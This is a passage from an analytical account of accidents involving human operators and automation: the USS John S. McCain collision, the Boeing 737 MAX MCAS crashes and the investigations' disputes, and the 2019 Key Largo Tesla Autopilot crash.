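Between 05:21 and 05:22, with the rudders centred and the engines matched, the ship turned about 12 degrees. In the 80 seconds after the crew began using the throttles, it turned 33 degrees. The turn started because the crew lost track of the steering, but the mismatched engines were probably the main reason the ship crossed the tanker's path.

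The captain and the executive officer, his second-in-command, could see that the rudders were at zero but could not explain why the ship was swinging left. The displayed shaft speeds would have explained it, and NTSB investigators who visited a similar destroyer could read them from almost anywhere on the bridge. But the crew were treating the problem as a steering emergency and were looking at the steering. At 05:22:45 the executive officer noticed that the ship was slowing less than it should have and told the captain, who ordered 5 knots. The engine displays would have shown them why, and the collision with the tanker was still more than a minute away.

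### The step the crew skipped

Unlike the pilots of flight 447, the McCain's crew started an emergency procedure within seconds. They chose the procedure for a loss of steering because they had misdiagnosed the problem, but it would probably have saved them anyway.

The first step when steering seemed lost was to press the "emergency-override-to-manual" button, a large red button at the helm. It transfers steering control to the station where it is pressed, so the helmsman would have regained control without knowing which station had it. According to the NTSB's findings, reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, pressing the button when the steering seemed to fail would have restored control and likely avoided the collision.

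Two people missed that step for different reasons. The helmsman, like many sailors on the ship, mistakenly believed the button sent control to aft steering. The officer of the deck, who was responsible for the ship's safe navigation and had qualified for the job three weeks earlier, told him to go on to the next step. According to Soule, she told investigators she thought the steering was already in backup manual mode, which would have made an override to manual pointless.

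The steering had been in backup manual for about 45 minutes, until the unnoticed change at 05:20:39. Her decision was therefore a mode error, in this case one of omission. The button's name may have encouraged the error, since it refers to the resulting mode and not to the station that gains control. The word "doubtful" in the title of the airspeed procedure had similarly misled some airline crews.

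The rest of the response was a mixture:

- **Switching to the standby steering units.** The crew did this within 15 seconds of the order. It is the right response to a broken steering unit, but no unit had broken, so it had no effect on who controlled the rudders.
- **Manning aft steering.** The ship had no complete list of who should go there in an emergency. The first sailor arrived after almost a minute, and it was another minute before aft steering took control.
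- **Warning other ships.** The crew changed the mast lights to two reds, the signal for a ship that cannot manoeuvre. They did not make the radio call that the captain's standing orders required, and neither ship sounded the five short whistle blasts that signal danger.

A helmsman in aft steering took control without checking the position set on his console, which was 33 degrees left, and the rudders briefly swung the wrong way. According to Soule's summary, this happened at the second takeover. The crew there then applied right rudder, which nearly stopped the turn about 14 seconds before the impact.

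In between, control had gone back to the bridge for 11 seconds. According to Miller and colleagues, a sailor on the bridge had finally pressed the red button, thinking it would help aft steering take over, but it took control away from aft steering instead. Professional Mariner reported that nobody on the bridge ever pressed it. The Navy's timeline fits Miller and colleagues' account better, because the helm regained control in backup manual mode, as it would after someone pressed the button. In both accounts, nobody pressed it when it would have helped.

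The crew's failure to radio a warning may matter as much as the missing button. Everyone on the bridge believed the ship was out of control, and they could have told nearby ships so without understanding the steering system. The tanker's master saw the destroyer turn towards him but expected it to pass ahead, and he reduced speed only when a collision looked likely. The NTSB concluded that he could not reasonably have recognised the danger in time, and that the lack of a radio call had deprived him of information he needed. It is uncertain whether a warning at 05:21 would have been enough, since a loaded tanker slows gradually and the two ships were already within 600 yards of each other.

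### What the instructions left out

The captain's order called for two operations that the crew had to carry out largely without written help. Soule lists the gaps that the NTSB found in the Navy's operating guidance, the system's technical manual and the ship's own procedures:

- The operating guidance had no steps for moving engine control from one bridge station to another.
- It did not explain how to join or separate the throttles, and did not warn that some actions separate them automatically.
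- The technical manual did not explain how to gang the throttles or what the "ganged" indicator meant.
- The ship's own procedures did not cover moving the steering between bridge stations.

Sailors could qualify for the helm and lee helm without showing that they could transfer steering control. The captain had signed the boatswain's mate's qualification on the day he came aboard. The chief petty officer responsible for teaching the watch had received at most an hour of instruction, and the Navy found that the senior officer in charge of training standards did not understand how to transfer steering either. The crew was also tired. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, and the lee helmsman reported that he had not slept at all that night.

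A short read-do checklist for splitting the helm could have caught both errors before they had consequences. It would need only two checks after the transfer. Each sailor would read out which station had the steering, and the lee helmsman would move one throttle and confirm that both responded. Pilots skip callouts on ordinary flights, as the Asiana case showed, but a crew doing something for only the second or third time has more reason to read from a card. The crew would also have had to use the card at a calmer moment. The NTSB advised against changing the setup of critical controls during risky manoeuvres unless it was unavoidable, and thought that doing so among other ships had raised the risk of an accident.

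### The Navy, the NTSB and ProPublica

These accounts agree on nearly all the events and disagree about which of them to call the cause.

The Navy's 2017 report concentrated on the ship, listing failures of training, seamanship and navigation, and leadership. It most heavily criticised a decision made before the emergency. The captain had scheduled the sea and anchor detail, a larger and more specialised team for narrow waters, for 06:00, although the ship entered the channel at 05:20. The navigator, the operations officer and the executive officer had all advised him to call it earlier, but he wanted the crew to get another hour of sleep. The Navy thought a collision would have been unlikely with that team in place.

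This is plausible, because the team would have included a more highly qualified helmsman and lee helmsman, who might have transferred the throttles properly or handled both tasks at the helm. But the Navy's findings about training weaken the argument, because senior sailors on this ship did not necessarily know this console, and experienced sailors shared the helmsman's mistake about the red button.

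The NTSB gave the probable cause as "a lack of effective operational oversight of the destroyer by the US Navy", which had led to poor training and inadequate bridge procedures. It named as contributing factors the bridge team's loss of situation awareness, its failure to follow the loss-of-steering procedure, and the use of backup manual mode. The board also found that the touchscreen design had made the operators' errors more likely, but did not include it in the statement of probable cause.

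The emphasis on oversight is open to question. In one mode of the steering system, a person could take control of the ship from another without the other knowing, and the sign of the transfer was a small green label. Better oversight might have led the crew to check the label, but it would not have made the label easier to notice. The board also recommended, as Naval Technology reported, that the Navy permanently direct these destroyers to use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. Those modes require two people to transfer control, which would have been a real barrier to an unnoticed transfer that morning. But the guidance already treated those modes as normal, and captains had departed from it because they did not trust the system, so a stricter rule would last only if the false alarms stopped.

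Miller and colleagues treated the design of the IBNS as central to the accident and argued that the Navy had punished sailors for failing to master a system that the Navy itself did not fully understand. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, dropped that charge before his trial, and accepted a guilty plea to dereliction of duty. The chief petty officer pleaded guilty to the same offence and lost a rank, which cost him an estimated $200,000 in retirement pay. The Navy also removed or forced out five commanders above the captain, four of them admirals, but Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone who had developed or deployed the IBNS.

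Their best evidence is the instructions that Navy engineers sent to the whole class of destroyers after studying the system, before the Navy decided to prosecute. The engineers warned that having four places on the bridge to control the ship could lead to an "inadvertent transfer of control", and that the instructions on board lacked clear steps for transferring steering and thrust. They also ordered captains to split the helm whenever they used the IBNS, as the McCain's captain had tried to do. A separate Navy review in 2017 criticised designers for adding automation to save money without considering the people who would operate it.

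ProPublica went further in an article about its 3D replica of the console, wondering "how any amount of training could have been adequate". This overstates the case. The reporters had to estimate some of the settings, and the official findings describe a crew with almost no training, so the accident cannot show how a well-trained crew would have done. Destroyers had also sailed with versions of the system since 2011 without a major accident. But that record is not very reassuring, because the Navy's database for serious equipment problems held no report mentioning the IBNS until 2018. Crews had dealt with its faults by rebooting it, much as Turkish Airlines pilots had flown with faulty altimeters without reporting them.

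By 2019 the Navy had decided to change the system, but its spokesman still maintained that it had not played a major role.

### Back to levers

In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would return its destroyers to physical throttles and a traditional helm. Eckstein (2019) reported in USNI News that the work would begin within 18 to 24 months and that crews had overwhelmingly told the Navy they preferred mechanical controls. The NTSB had argued for levers in its report because an operator can see or feel whether two levers are together, and which way and how hard they are being pushed.

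On the McCain, physical throttle levers would have dealt with the engine problem, because a sailor who pulls back one lever of a pair can hardly miss the other. Moving levers did not help the Asiana pilots, but the lee helmsman would have had his hands on the McCain's levers at the moment of the error. Levers alone would not have told the helmsman who had control of the steering. That improvement depends on the simplified touchscreens that the Navy planned to install with the levers.

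The Navy told ProPublica in late 2019 that it would fit the new controls to destroyers under construction and to 32 existing ships over the next seven years, until about the end of 2026. Northrop Grumman would do the work. The schedule was ambitious because the Navy had installed the original system on only three or four ships a year, during maintenance periods fixed long in advance. At that rate, 32 ships would take at least eight years, though replacing part of a console may be quicker than installing the whole network.

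Until a ship gets its new controls, its crew depends on instructions and training. In autumn 2018 the Navy began requiring captains to certify that their crews could transfer control between stations. It also introduced watch schedules with fixed daily hours to reduce fatigue. Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019) quoted officials who said a reform council had already carried out more than 100 recommendations, some of which went beyond the NTSB's.

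Such measures may not last. *Shipboard Steering Casualties*, a Naval Safety Command lesson sheet on the McCain accident and several narrow escapes, cites a Navy study, "The Half-Life of Scared", which found that crews tend to slip back into old habits about six months after a major accident.

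## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes: a checklist used as the safeguard against a design fault

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed within five months of each other. Lion Air flight 610 dived into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 hit farmland southeast of Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after it began its takeoff run. All 346 people on the two aircraft died. On both flights, false readings from a single sensor activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

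Boeing had counted on pilots to stop such a fault with an existing emergency checklist. After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to expand that checklist and let the aircraft keep flying. Ethiopian 302 was the first flight known to have experienced the fault after that order.

### How MCAS worked and why it repeated

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at an airliner's tail. Its angle sets the aircraft's nose-up or nose-down balance, which pilots call trim. The control column moves the elevators, smaller surfaces hinged to the back of the stabiliser. When the stabiliser is badly out of position, pilots have to pull or push hard on the column to hold the nose where they want it, so they adjust the stabiliser until the force disappears. On a 737, they do this with electric thumb switches on the control wheel or by cranking a large trim wheel by hand.

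The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), its report ASR-19-01, the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added MCAS to counter this tendency at fairly high speeds, and later extended it to low speeds. As delivered, it worked like this:

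1. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted.
2. It took the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for up to about ten seconds.
3. When the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the thumb switches. If the reading was still high five seconds after he released them, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again.

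With a working sensor, the nose comes down, the angle of attack falls and MCAS undoes its own input. With a sensor stuck on a high value, MCAS never undoes its input and can keep activating for the rest of the flight. The pilot's natural correction therefore held it off for only five seconds. If he corrected by less than MCAS had moved the stabiliser, the next activation started with the stabiliser further nose-down than before.

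Pilots had no display showing that MCAS was active, and the manuals did not describe it. In its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, attributed the loss of control to a faulty sensor that was the only source of data for this undisclosed system. The trim wheels spun noisily whenever the stabiliser moved. But MCAS was an extension of the speed trim system, which also turns the wheels during ordinary manual flight, so a 737 pilot could hear them without thinking that anything was wrong.

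### The response Boeing assumed

Manufacturers rate each possible failure by how bad its effects would be, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the category for failures that reduce control or add to the crew's workload. It ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

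The rating depended on what the pilots would do. Boeing told the NTSB that it had followed FAA guidance in assuming that:

- pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls;
- doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength;
- they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column;
- they would follow the memory items they had learned.

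If the stabiliser kept moving, Boeing expected crews to recognise a runaway stabiliser, a fault 737 pilots already trained for. The procedure was to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, move two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim motor, and trim by hand. Investigators for the US House of Representatives' transport committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond in four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

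Boeing checked its rating with pilots in a simulator, but it tested only the movement of the stabiliser. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading, which would also have set off the stick shaker and warnings of conflicting speeds and altitudes. The pilots therefore had only one problem to solve, and its symptoms matched those on the checklist.

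An MCAS fault was harder to match to the runaway stabiliser checklist, which was for a stabiliser that kept moving. MCAS moved the stabiliser for several seconds, stopped when the pilot trimmed, and started again after a pause. A pilot who had just corrected the trim could reasonably believe the problem was fixed.

### Two Lion Air crews, one aircraft

The aircraft that crashed as flight 610 had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the evening before with a different crew. Mechanics had just replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor, and the replacement read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted off and continued for the whole flight. His speed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's. MCAS began to push the nose down once the flaps were up.

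The crew countered several activations with the thumb switches before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. A suggestion from a third Lion Air pilot, who was riding in the cockpit, led the captain to use the cutout switches. When the captain switched the electric trim back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it out again. They flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

This crew responded largely as Boeing had assumed pilots would, but more slowly and with an extra person in the cockpit who was not flying. The column was probably not very heavy when they moved the switches, because they had been trimming the nose back up after each activation. They ran three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, and continued to their destination without knowing what was wrong. The captain reported to the airline that the speed trim system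 was running in the wrong direction.

In the maintenance record he entered the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the system that adjusts how heavy the column feels. He did not mention the stick shaker or the runaway-stabiliser checklist. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, which reproduces part of the Indonesian report, lists this omission among the contributing factors because it made it harder for the mechanics in Jakarta and the next crew to take the right action. The checklist had saved the flight but left the fault on the aircraft, so others depended on a full written entry to warn them.

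The next morning, the crew of flight 610 had the same symptoms. The first officer asked the controller to confirm their altitude and later their speed. After the first two activations the crew extended the flaps, which disabled MCAS, and nothing pushed the nose down for almost two minutes. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS started again. They could not have known that extending the flaps had stopped it, because nobody had told them that the system existed or that it worked only with the flaps up.

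MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The captain trimmed against it each time, which kept the aircraft controllable for most of that period. The first officer was searching the handbook for the unreliable-airspeed checklist. Near the end the captain handed him the controls, and the last few corrections were too small. Neither pilot ran the runaway-stabiliser procedure.

The Indonesian investigators attributed the crash to nine contributing factors, not to Boeing alone. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarises their view that Boeing set off a chain of events that needed other factors to end in disaster. One factor was the crew's difficulty in managing the alerts, the automated system's repeated activations and a stream of radio messages. The investigators linked this to weaknesses in manual flying, in using non-normal checklists and in communication that had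 already appeared in training. Euronews (2019) summed up the findings as design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, and added that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly when the automated system malfunctioned. The crew's weaknesses and the undisclosed system could both help explain the crash, but the Denpasar flight suggests that even a crew that coped had little margin, since it needed several activations and a third pilot to work out what to do.

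### The emergency directive of November 2018

Boeing issued a bulletin for pilots on 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, and the FAA made its contents compulsory the next day, as AIN (2018) reported. In its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018), the FAA explained that one sensor reading too high could make the aircraft trim nose-down repeatedly, and warned of "excessive nose-down attitude, significant altitude loss, and possible impact with terrain". The FAA did not ground the aircraft. Airlines had three days to amend the flight manual, according to AVweb's *Emergency AD Issued On B737 Max*.

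The amendment gave pilots a better chance of recognising the fault by listing signs that could accompany it, including a stick shaker on one side only, airspeed readings that disagreed, an autopilot that would not engage and a control column that grew steadily heavier. It told pilots to run the existing runaway-stabiliser procedure and leave the stabiliser trim switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight.

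The FAA left out a good deal that a crew could have used:

- **The system itself.** The directive did not name MCAS or explain that it worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. Boeing described MCAS to airlines a few days later.
- **The importance of trimming first.** A note said that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column before moving the cutout switches. It did not warn that, if they moved the switches with the nose still trimmed far down, the hand wheel might be too stiff to turn.
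- **Speed.** The directive had no warning that high speed would make the column and the wheel harder to move.
- **Practice.** It required a change to a manual, with no simulator session.

The FAA regarded the directive as an interim measure while Boeing rewrote the software. In December 2018, FAA engineers projected that the uncorrected design would cause about 15 fatal accidents over the lifetime of a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft, in an analysis that the House transport committee made public a year later. The agency therefore knew that the design had to change, but judged that the amended checklist made the aircraft safe enough to fly for some months.

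That judgement had some support, since a crew had already stopped the fault with those switches without the FAA's description. But flight 447, whose crew never started the procedure for the fault they had identified, had shown that a written procedure does little for a crew that is overwhelmed when the fault begins. The amended page gave pilots information that the Lion Air crews had lacked, but it did not reduce the number of alarms or the time pressure.

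### Ethiopian 302: the crew that used the switches

The captain of flight 302 was 29 and had flown 1,417 hours in command of 737s. The first officer had flown about 300 hours in total. Seconds after liftoff, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one stayed near 15. The captain's stick shaker started, and his speed and altitude readings fell below the true values.

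The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reconstructs the next five minutes from the recorders. The captain got the autopilot to engage on the third attempt. It was using a false minimum speed calculated from the bad sensor, so it lowered the nose to accelerate. While it was engaged, the captain ordered the flaps up. The autopilot disconnected by itself after about half a minute, the flaps finished retracting four seconds later, and MCAS then activated for the first time.

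The stabiliser's position explains most of what followed. It is measured on a scale from 0 (fully nose-down) to 17, and it was at 5.6 at take-off.

| Time | Stabiliser | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00–05:40:09 | 4.6 to 2.1 | MCAS activates for nine seconds |
| 05:40:14 | 2.3 | Captain trims nose-up for two seconds |
| 05:40:22 | | MCAS activates again |
| 05:40:28–05:40:37 | 2.3 by the end | Captain trims nose-up for nine seconds, which interrupts MCAS |
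| 05:40:38 | 2.3 | Crew moves the cutout switches; speed 332 knots |
| 05:40:43 | 2.3 | MCAS activates but can't move the stabiliser |
| 05:41:56 | | First officer reports that trimming by hand is not working |
| 05:43:11 | 2.3 | Two brief electric trim inputs, so the switches are back on |
| 05:43:21 | 2.3 to 1 | MCAS activates for about five seconds |
| 05:43:44 | | Recordings stop |

The first officer twice suggested the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. They moved the switches less than 40 seconds after MCAS first activated, much sooner than the Denpasar crew had, and the next activation had no effect. But the captain had reversed only the second activation and a fraction of the first, and the cutout switches also disabled the thumb switches, the quickest way to correct the stabiliser.

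Both pilots then pulled on their columns. The force averaged 94 pounds. The nose rose when they pulled together and sank when one pulled alone, so the first officer had to help hold it up while working the radio. The captain also relied on him to turn the trim wheel. He tried it for a few seconds and reported that it wasn't working. The wheel turns a long screw that sets the angle of the stabiliser, and the air load on that screw grows with speed and with the pull on the elevators. By then the aircraft was at about 340 knots, the highest speed for which Boeing had approved it, and was still accelerating.

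The aircraft was accelerating because the engines were still near takeoff power. The autothrottle should have changed to its climb mode, but conflicting speed data caused by the bad sensor prevented this, and its annunciation stayed at ARM. No alert accompanied the failure, and neither pilot mentioned the annunciation. The overspeed warning sounded continuously from 05:41:21, and both pilots remarked on the speed, but nobody reduced the thrust.

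Shortly after 05:43 the captain said that their pull was not enough, then said "put them up". The recorder picked up a click like that of the cutout switches. Two brief trim inputs followed. MCAS activated five seconds after the second, as it had each time before. The pilots pulled with up to 180 pounds of force, but the nose continued to drop. At the end of the recording the aircraft was more than 40 degrees nose-down at 500 knots.

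### Did the crew follow the procedure?

Ethiopia had maintained since its first findings in April 2019 that the crew had followed the manufacturer's procedures. Its final report attributed the probable cause entirely to the aircraft. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the report's wording, which begins with repetitive, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS and describes the MCAS activation as unrecoverable.

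The NTSB and the BEA both accepted that MCAS had contributed to the crash but objected to the rest of the Ethiopian report. As investigators for participating states, they had the right to have their comments appended. Ethiopia published the report without them, and the NTSB made the unusual decision to release its comments on its own website (NTSB, 2022). According to the BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, the Ethiopian report linked to a BEA document that was not the version the BEA had asked to have appended.

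The recorded data can settle part of this. These are the steps of the runaway-stabiliser procedure, as the NTSB summarised it, with the FAA's addition about leaving the switches alone:

| Step | What the crew of flight 302 did |
|---|---|
| Hold the column firmly | Done |
| Disengage the autopilot | It had disconnected itself; they tried to re-engage it near the end |
| Disengage the autothrottle | Not done |
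| Move the switches to cutout | Done |
| Trim by hand | Attempted, without success |
| Leave the switches in cutout | Not done; they restored electric trim after about two and a half minutes |

The claim that the crew followed the procedure is therefore only partly right, because they carried out the step the FAA had emphasised most but not the whole procedure. Omitting the autothrottle step mattered because thrust increased the aircraft's speed, which made the trim wheel so hard to turn.

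The BEA concentrated on what happened before MCAS activated. When the stick shaker goes off, pilots are supposed to perform the stall recovery from memory, starting by disengaging the autopilot and the autothrottle. The captain lowered the nose but kept trying to engage the autopilot. When the airspeed readings disagree, pilots are supposed to follow the unreliable-airspeed checklist, which also begins with switching off the automation and then has them set a fixed nose angle and 80% engine power. The engines ran at about 94%. The BEA thought the pilots had probably never seen the messages about speed and altitude, since neither pilot mentioned them. It also criticised how little they said to each other, noting that the captain got no answer when he asked what was going on.

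Neither procedure was written for MCAS, but either could have kept the speed down and made the later problem easier to handle. Flight 302's airspeed checklists were similar to the red button on the McCain, which would have worked even though the crew had misdiagnosed the problem.

The agencies also faulted the captain's trimming. He could have held the thumb switch until the control column felt light. The BEA reported that crews who flew the sequence in Boeing's engineering simulator found it instinctive to trim as much as they needed, though they admitted that this was uncommon in normal flight. This is useful evidence of what the controls allowed but weaker evidence of what a startled crew would do, because pilots in such a session know what problem they are examining. According to FlightGlobal, the NTSB called the use of electric trim "minimal" and the decision to restore the switches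 contrary to procedure. It said that a crew following the procedures of the time could have recovered the aircraft.

This is hard to dispute for the first minute. If the captain had pressed the thumb switches for longer before releasing them at 05:40:37, the stabiliser would have been closer to balance when the crew cut its power. The case is much less clear after 05:41:21, when the crew had cut the power as instructed, the hand wheel would not move, and the procedure had no further step. Restoring the electric trim broke the rule, but it was the one remaining way to move the stabiliser. It might have worked if the captain had then held the thumb switches down, because MCAS waits five seconds after the pilot lets go. Nobody knows why his two inputs were so short.

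The investigators also disagreed about the sensor. The BEA cited tests by the sensor's manufacturer that ruled out every scenario except an object, most likely a bird, breaking off the vane. The Ethiopian investigators attributed the false readings to an electrical fault in the aircraft. NTSB (2023) raised further objections to the final report's findings.

Every party had a stake in the findings. Ethiopia's government was investigating an airline it owns, and the NTSB represented the United States, where the aircraft was built and certified. Former NTSB member John Lauber said in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that lawyers suing Boeing must have been happy with the Ethiopian report, but that safety lessons had been lost.

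The most useful of those lessons concerns the directive, whose instructions Ethiopian Airlines had distributed to its pilots through Logipad, the software on their electronic flight bags. The BEA noted that the airline could not tell whether a pilot had read or understood them. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* took this to mean that the airline had done little more than send the information out. The first officer quickly suggested the switches, which is good evidence that he knew the main instruction. But the crew remembered the easiest part and forgot the steps around it, as one would expect of people who had read a procedure but never practised it against this fault.

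### One fault, several checklists

The NTSB issued its report on assumed pilot responses in September 2019, before Indonesia or Ethiopia had finished its investigation. It found that the crews of the Denpasar flight and both accident flights had responded differently from one another, and that none had responded as Boeing had assumed.

Its explanation was the number of alerts. Before MCAS moved the stabiliser, a single false angle-of-attack reading had set off the stick shaker and warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. On flight 302, it had also set off a general caution light with an anti-ice warning. Several of these alerts had their own procedures, and the cockpit gave the crew no help in deciding which to run first. On most MAX aircraft, the message telling pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work, because Boeing's software had tied it to an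 optional gauge.

The NTSB drew on research showing that competing alerts can use up and narrow a pilot's attention and delay the most urgent response. FAA researchers had warned in 1996 that the secondary warnings from a major failure could hide the failure itself. In 2002 a study by the FAA and industry found no satisfactory method for estimating how likely crews were to err with a given design. Boeing's assumptions were consistent with the regulations, so the NTSB's criticism applied equally to the FAA, which had let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly without telling them to consider everything else the crew would be seeing and hearing.

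It made seven recommendations to the FAA:

1. Have Boeing reassess the MAX with all the alerts that could accompany a fault, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed.
2. Require the same of manufacturers for every other airliner type the FAA had certified.
3. Tell other countries' regulators about the problem.
4. Develop sound methods, with industry and human-factors experts, for testing assumptions about how pilots will respond.
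5. Write those methods into the certification rules and guidance.
6. Develop design standards for systems that help crews see which failure matters most.
7. Require such systems on airliners.

This list includes more training and better checklists only as possible results of the reassessment. The NTSB wanted manufacturers to find out how crews behave before deciding how much to ask of them. It also wanted cockpit systems to do some of the diagnosis that a non-normal checklist leaves to the pilots.

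### What changed by 2026

Regulators stopped relying on the checklist alone to guard against MCAS failures and grounded the MAX within days of the second crash. According to Boeing, the redesigned MCAS works only if both sensors agree, activates once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the column. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, the 2020 rule that replaced the emergency directive, required the new software, new display software, rerouted wiring and a sensor test, along with revised procedures that now served as a backup to the redesigned system. The agency also required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the MAX again.

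The general rules have changed more slowly. In December 2020 the US Congress passed a law that, from December 2022, barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner type unless its alerting system separates warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew set priorities. This resembles the NTSB's last two recommendations, although it does not apply to airliners already in service. The 737 has no such system, and the MAX 7 and MAX 10 were still awaiting certification in December 2022, when Congress exempted them. In return, Congress required Boeing to give the MAX family a further, calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker.

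The FAA also revised its rule on system safety assessments in 2024. Its guidance still allows a manufacturer to count on the crew's corrective action if the task is reasonable and needs no exceptional skill or strength, which is close to what Boeing assumed about MCAS. Manufacturers have to make some such assumption because no designer can automate the response to every failure. But its reliability depends on how it is tested, and Boeing's test pilots had never faced the stick shaker and false speed readings that came with the fault on all three flights.

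## The 2019 Key Largo crash: a driver who expected Autopilot to brake

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home along an unlit two-lane road near Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

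Tesla relied on the car's owner to catch Autopilot's mistakes, as Boeing had relied on trained pilots to handle MCAS malfunctions, but the owner's only guidance was a manual, some on-screen messages and a prompt to keep his hands on the wheel.

The most detailed account of the crash is in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims against Tesla a jury should hear. At that stage a judge must read disputed evidence in favour of the side that wants a trial, here the victims' side, but the two sides agreed on most of the facts of the drive.

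### What the accelerator overrode

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows the car for a vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The industry classifies it as a Level 2 system, which means the driver must supervise it at all times. The car also had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

The cruise control was limited to 45 mph on roads that were not highways. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. As with ordinary cruise control, this overrode the set speed until he released the pedal. While he held it down, the cruise control would not brake, but Autosteer kept steering. Autopilot stayed engaged because he kept the pedal less than 20% of the way down.

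This resembles HOLD mode on the Boeing 777, in which the autothrottle was on but no longer controlled the speed. The Tesla may have been more misleading, because the car kept itself in its lane, which was a constant sign to the driver that the system was working.

Tesla and the plaintiffs disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency braking. That system and the collision warning could both work at up to 90 mph, but neither activated.

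### What the car showed and what McGee expected

After a driver had overridden the cruise control for six seconds, the dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. McGee's car showed this message 66 seconds before the crash. It gave him no other alert until 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot shut itself off for no recorded reason and displayed a visual warning while he was looking at the floor.

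The car's cameras had picked up the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. According to the plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, the car detected the stop sign from 61 metres away. At 62 mph it would cover that distance in just over two seconds, though the Tahoe stood somewhat beyond the sign. A chime at that moment would have come late, but it might still have helped. McGee could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds before reaching it.

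His testimony shows he knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that it would not stop for signs or traffic lights, and that watching for them was his job. But he thought of it as a "copilot" that would avoid collisions, and he expected it to stop for a parked car.

It is unclear whether this was a mode error. It was if the car would have braked for the Tahoe with McGee's foot off the pedal, because he was then relying on a function he had suspended without realising it. But nobody established that it would have braked. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, thought the emergency systems had probably not activated because of the Tahoe's angle, the lighting, the car's speed and other visual conditions. If so, McGee was wrong about what Autopilot could do in any mode, and the pedal mattered mainly because it made the car go faster.

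His testimony also came long after the crash. Minutes after it, he told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and was looking down, and he told police that he was using cruise control. He didn't blame the car for failing to stop in either statement, as the order quotes them. This doesn't disprove his later account, since a driver can easily rely on a machine without thinking about it, but the early statements are better evidence of what was on his mind.

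### The warnings as a procedure

The owner's manual limited Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver holding the wheel. Card Sound Road, where McGee was driving, had cross traffic, pedestrians and sharp curves. The car had the GPS data to tell what class of road it was on, but it still let him switch Autopilot on there.

McGee could open the manual on the car's touchscreen, but Cummings noted that he did not know this. Tesla and the plaintiffs disputed whether he had read it at all. *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that Bloom found the wording of the warnings apparently unambiguous but let the plaintiffs argue that drivers could not easily access them. Tesla gave buyers no formal instruction. According to Cummings, Tesla's experts acknowledged that drivers learned the system mostly by trial and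 error. McGee had watched some videos, one of which showed people driving with their hands off the wheel.

The car enforced only one of these instructions, to keep hands on the wheel. A sensor measured the turning force on the steering wheel, and if it detected none, the car displayed messages and sounded chimes. After three warnings, a "strikeout" disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

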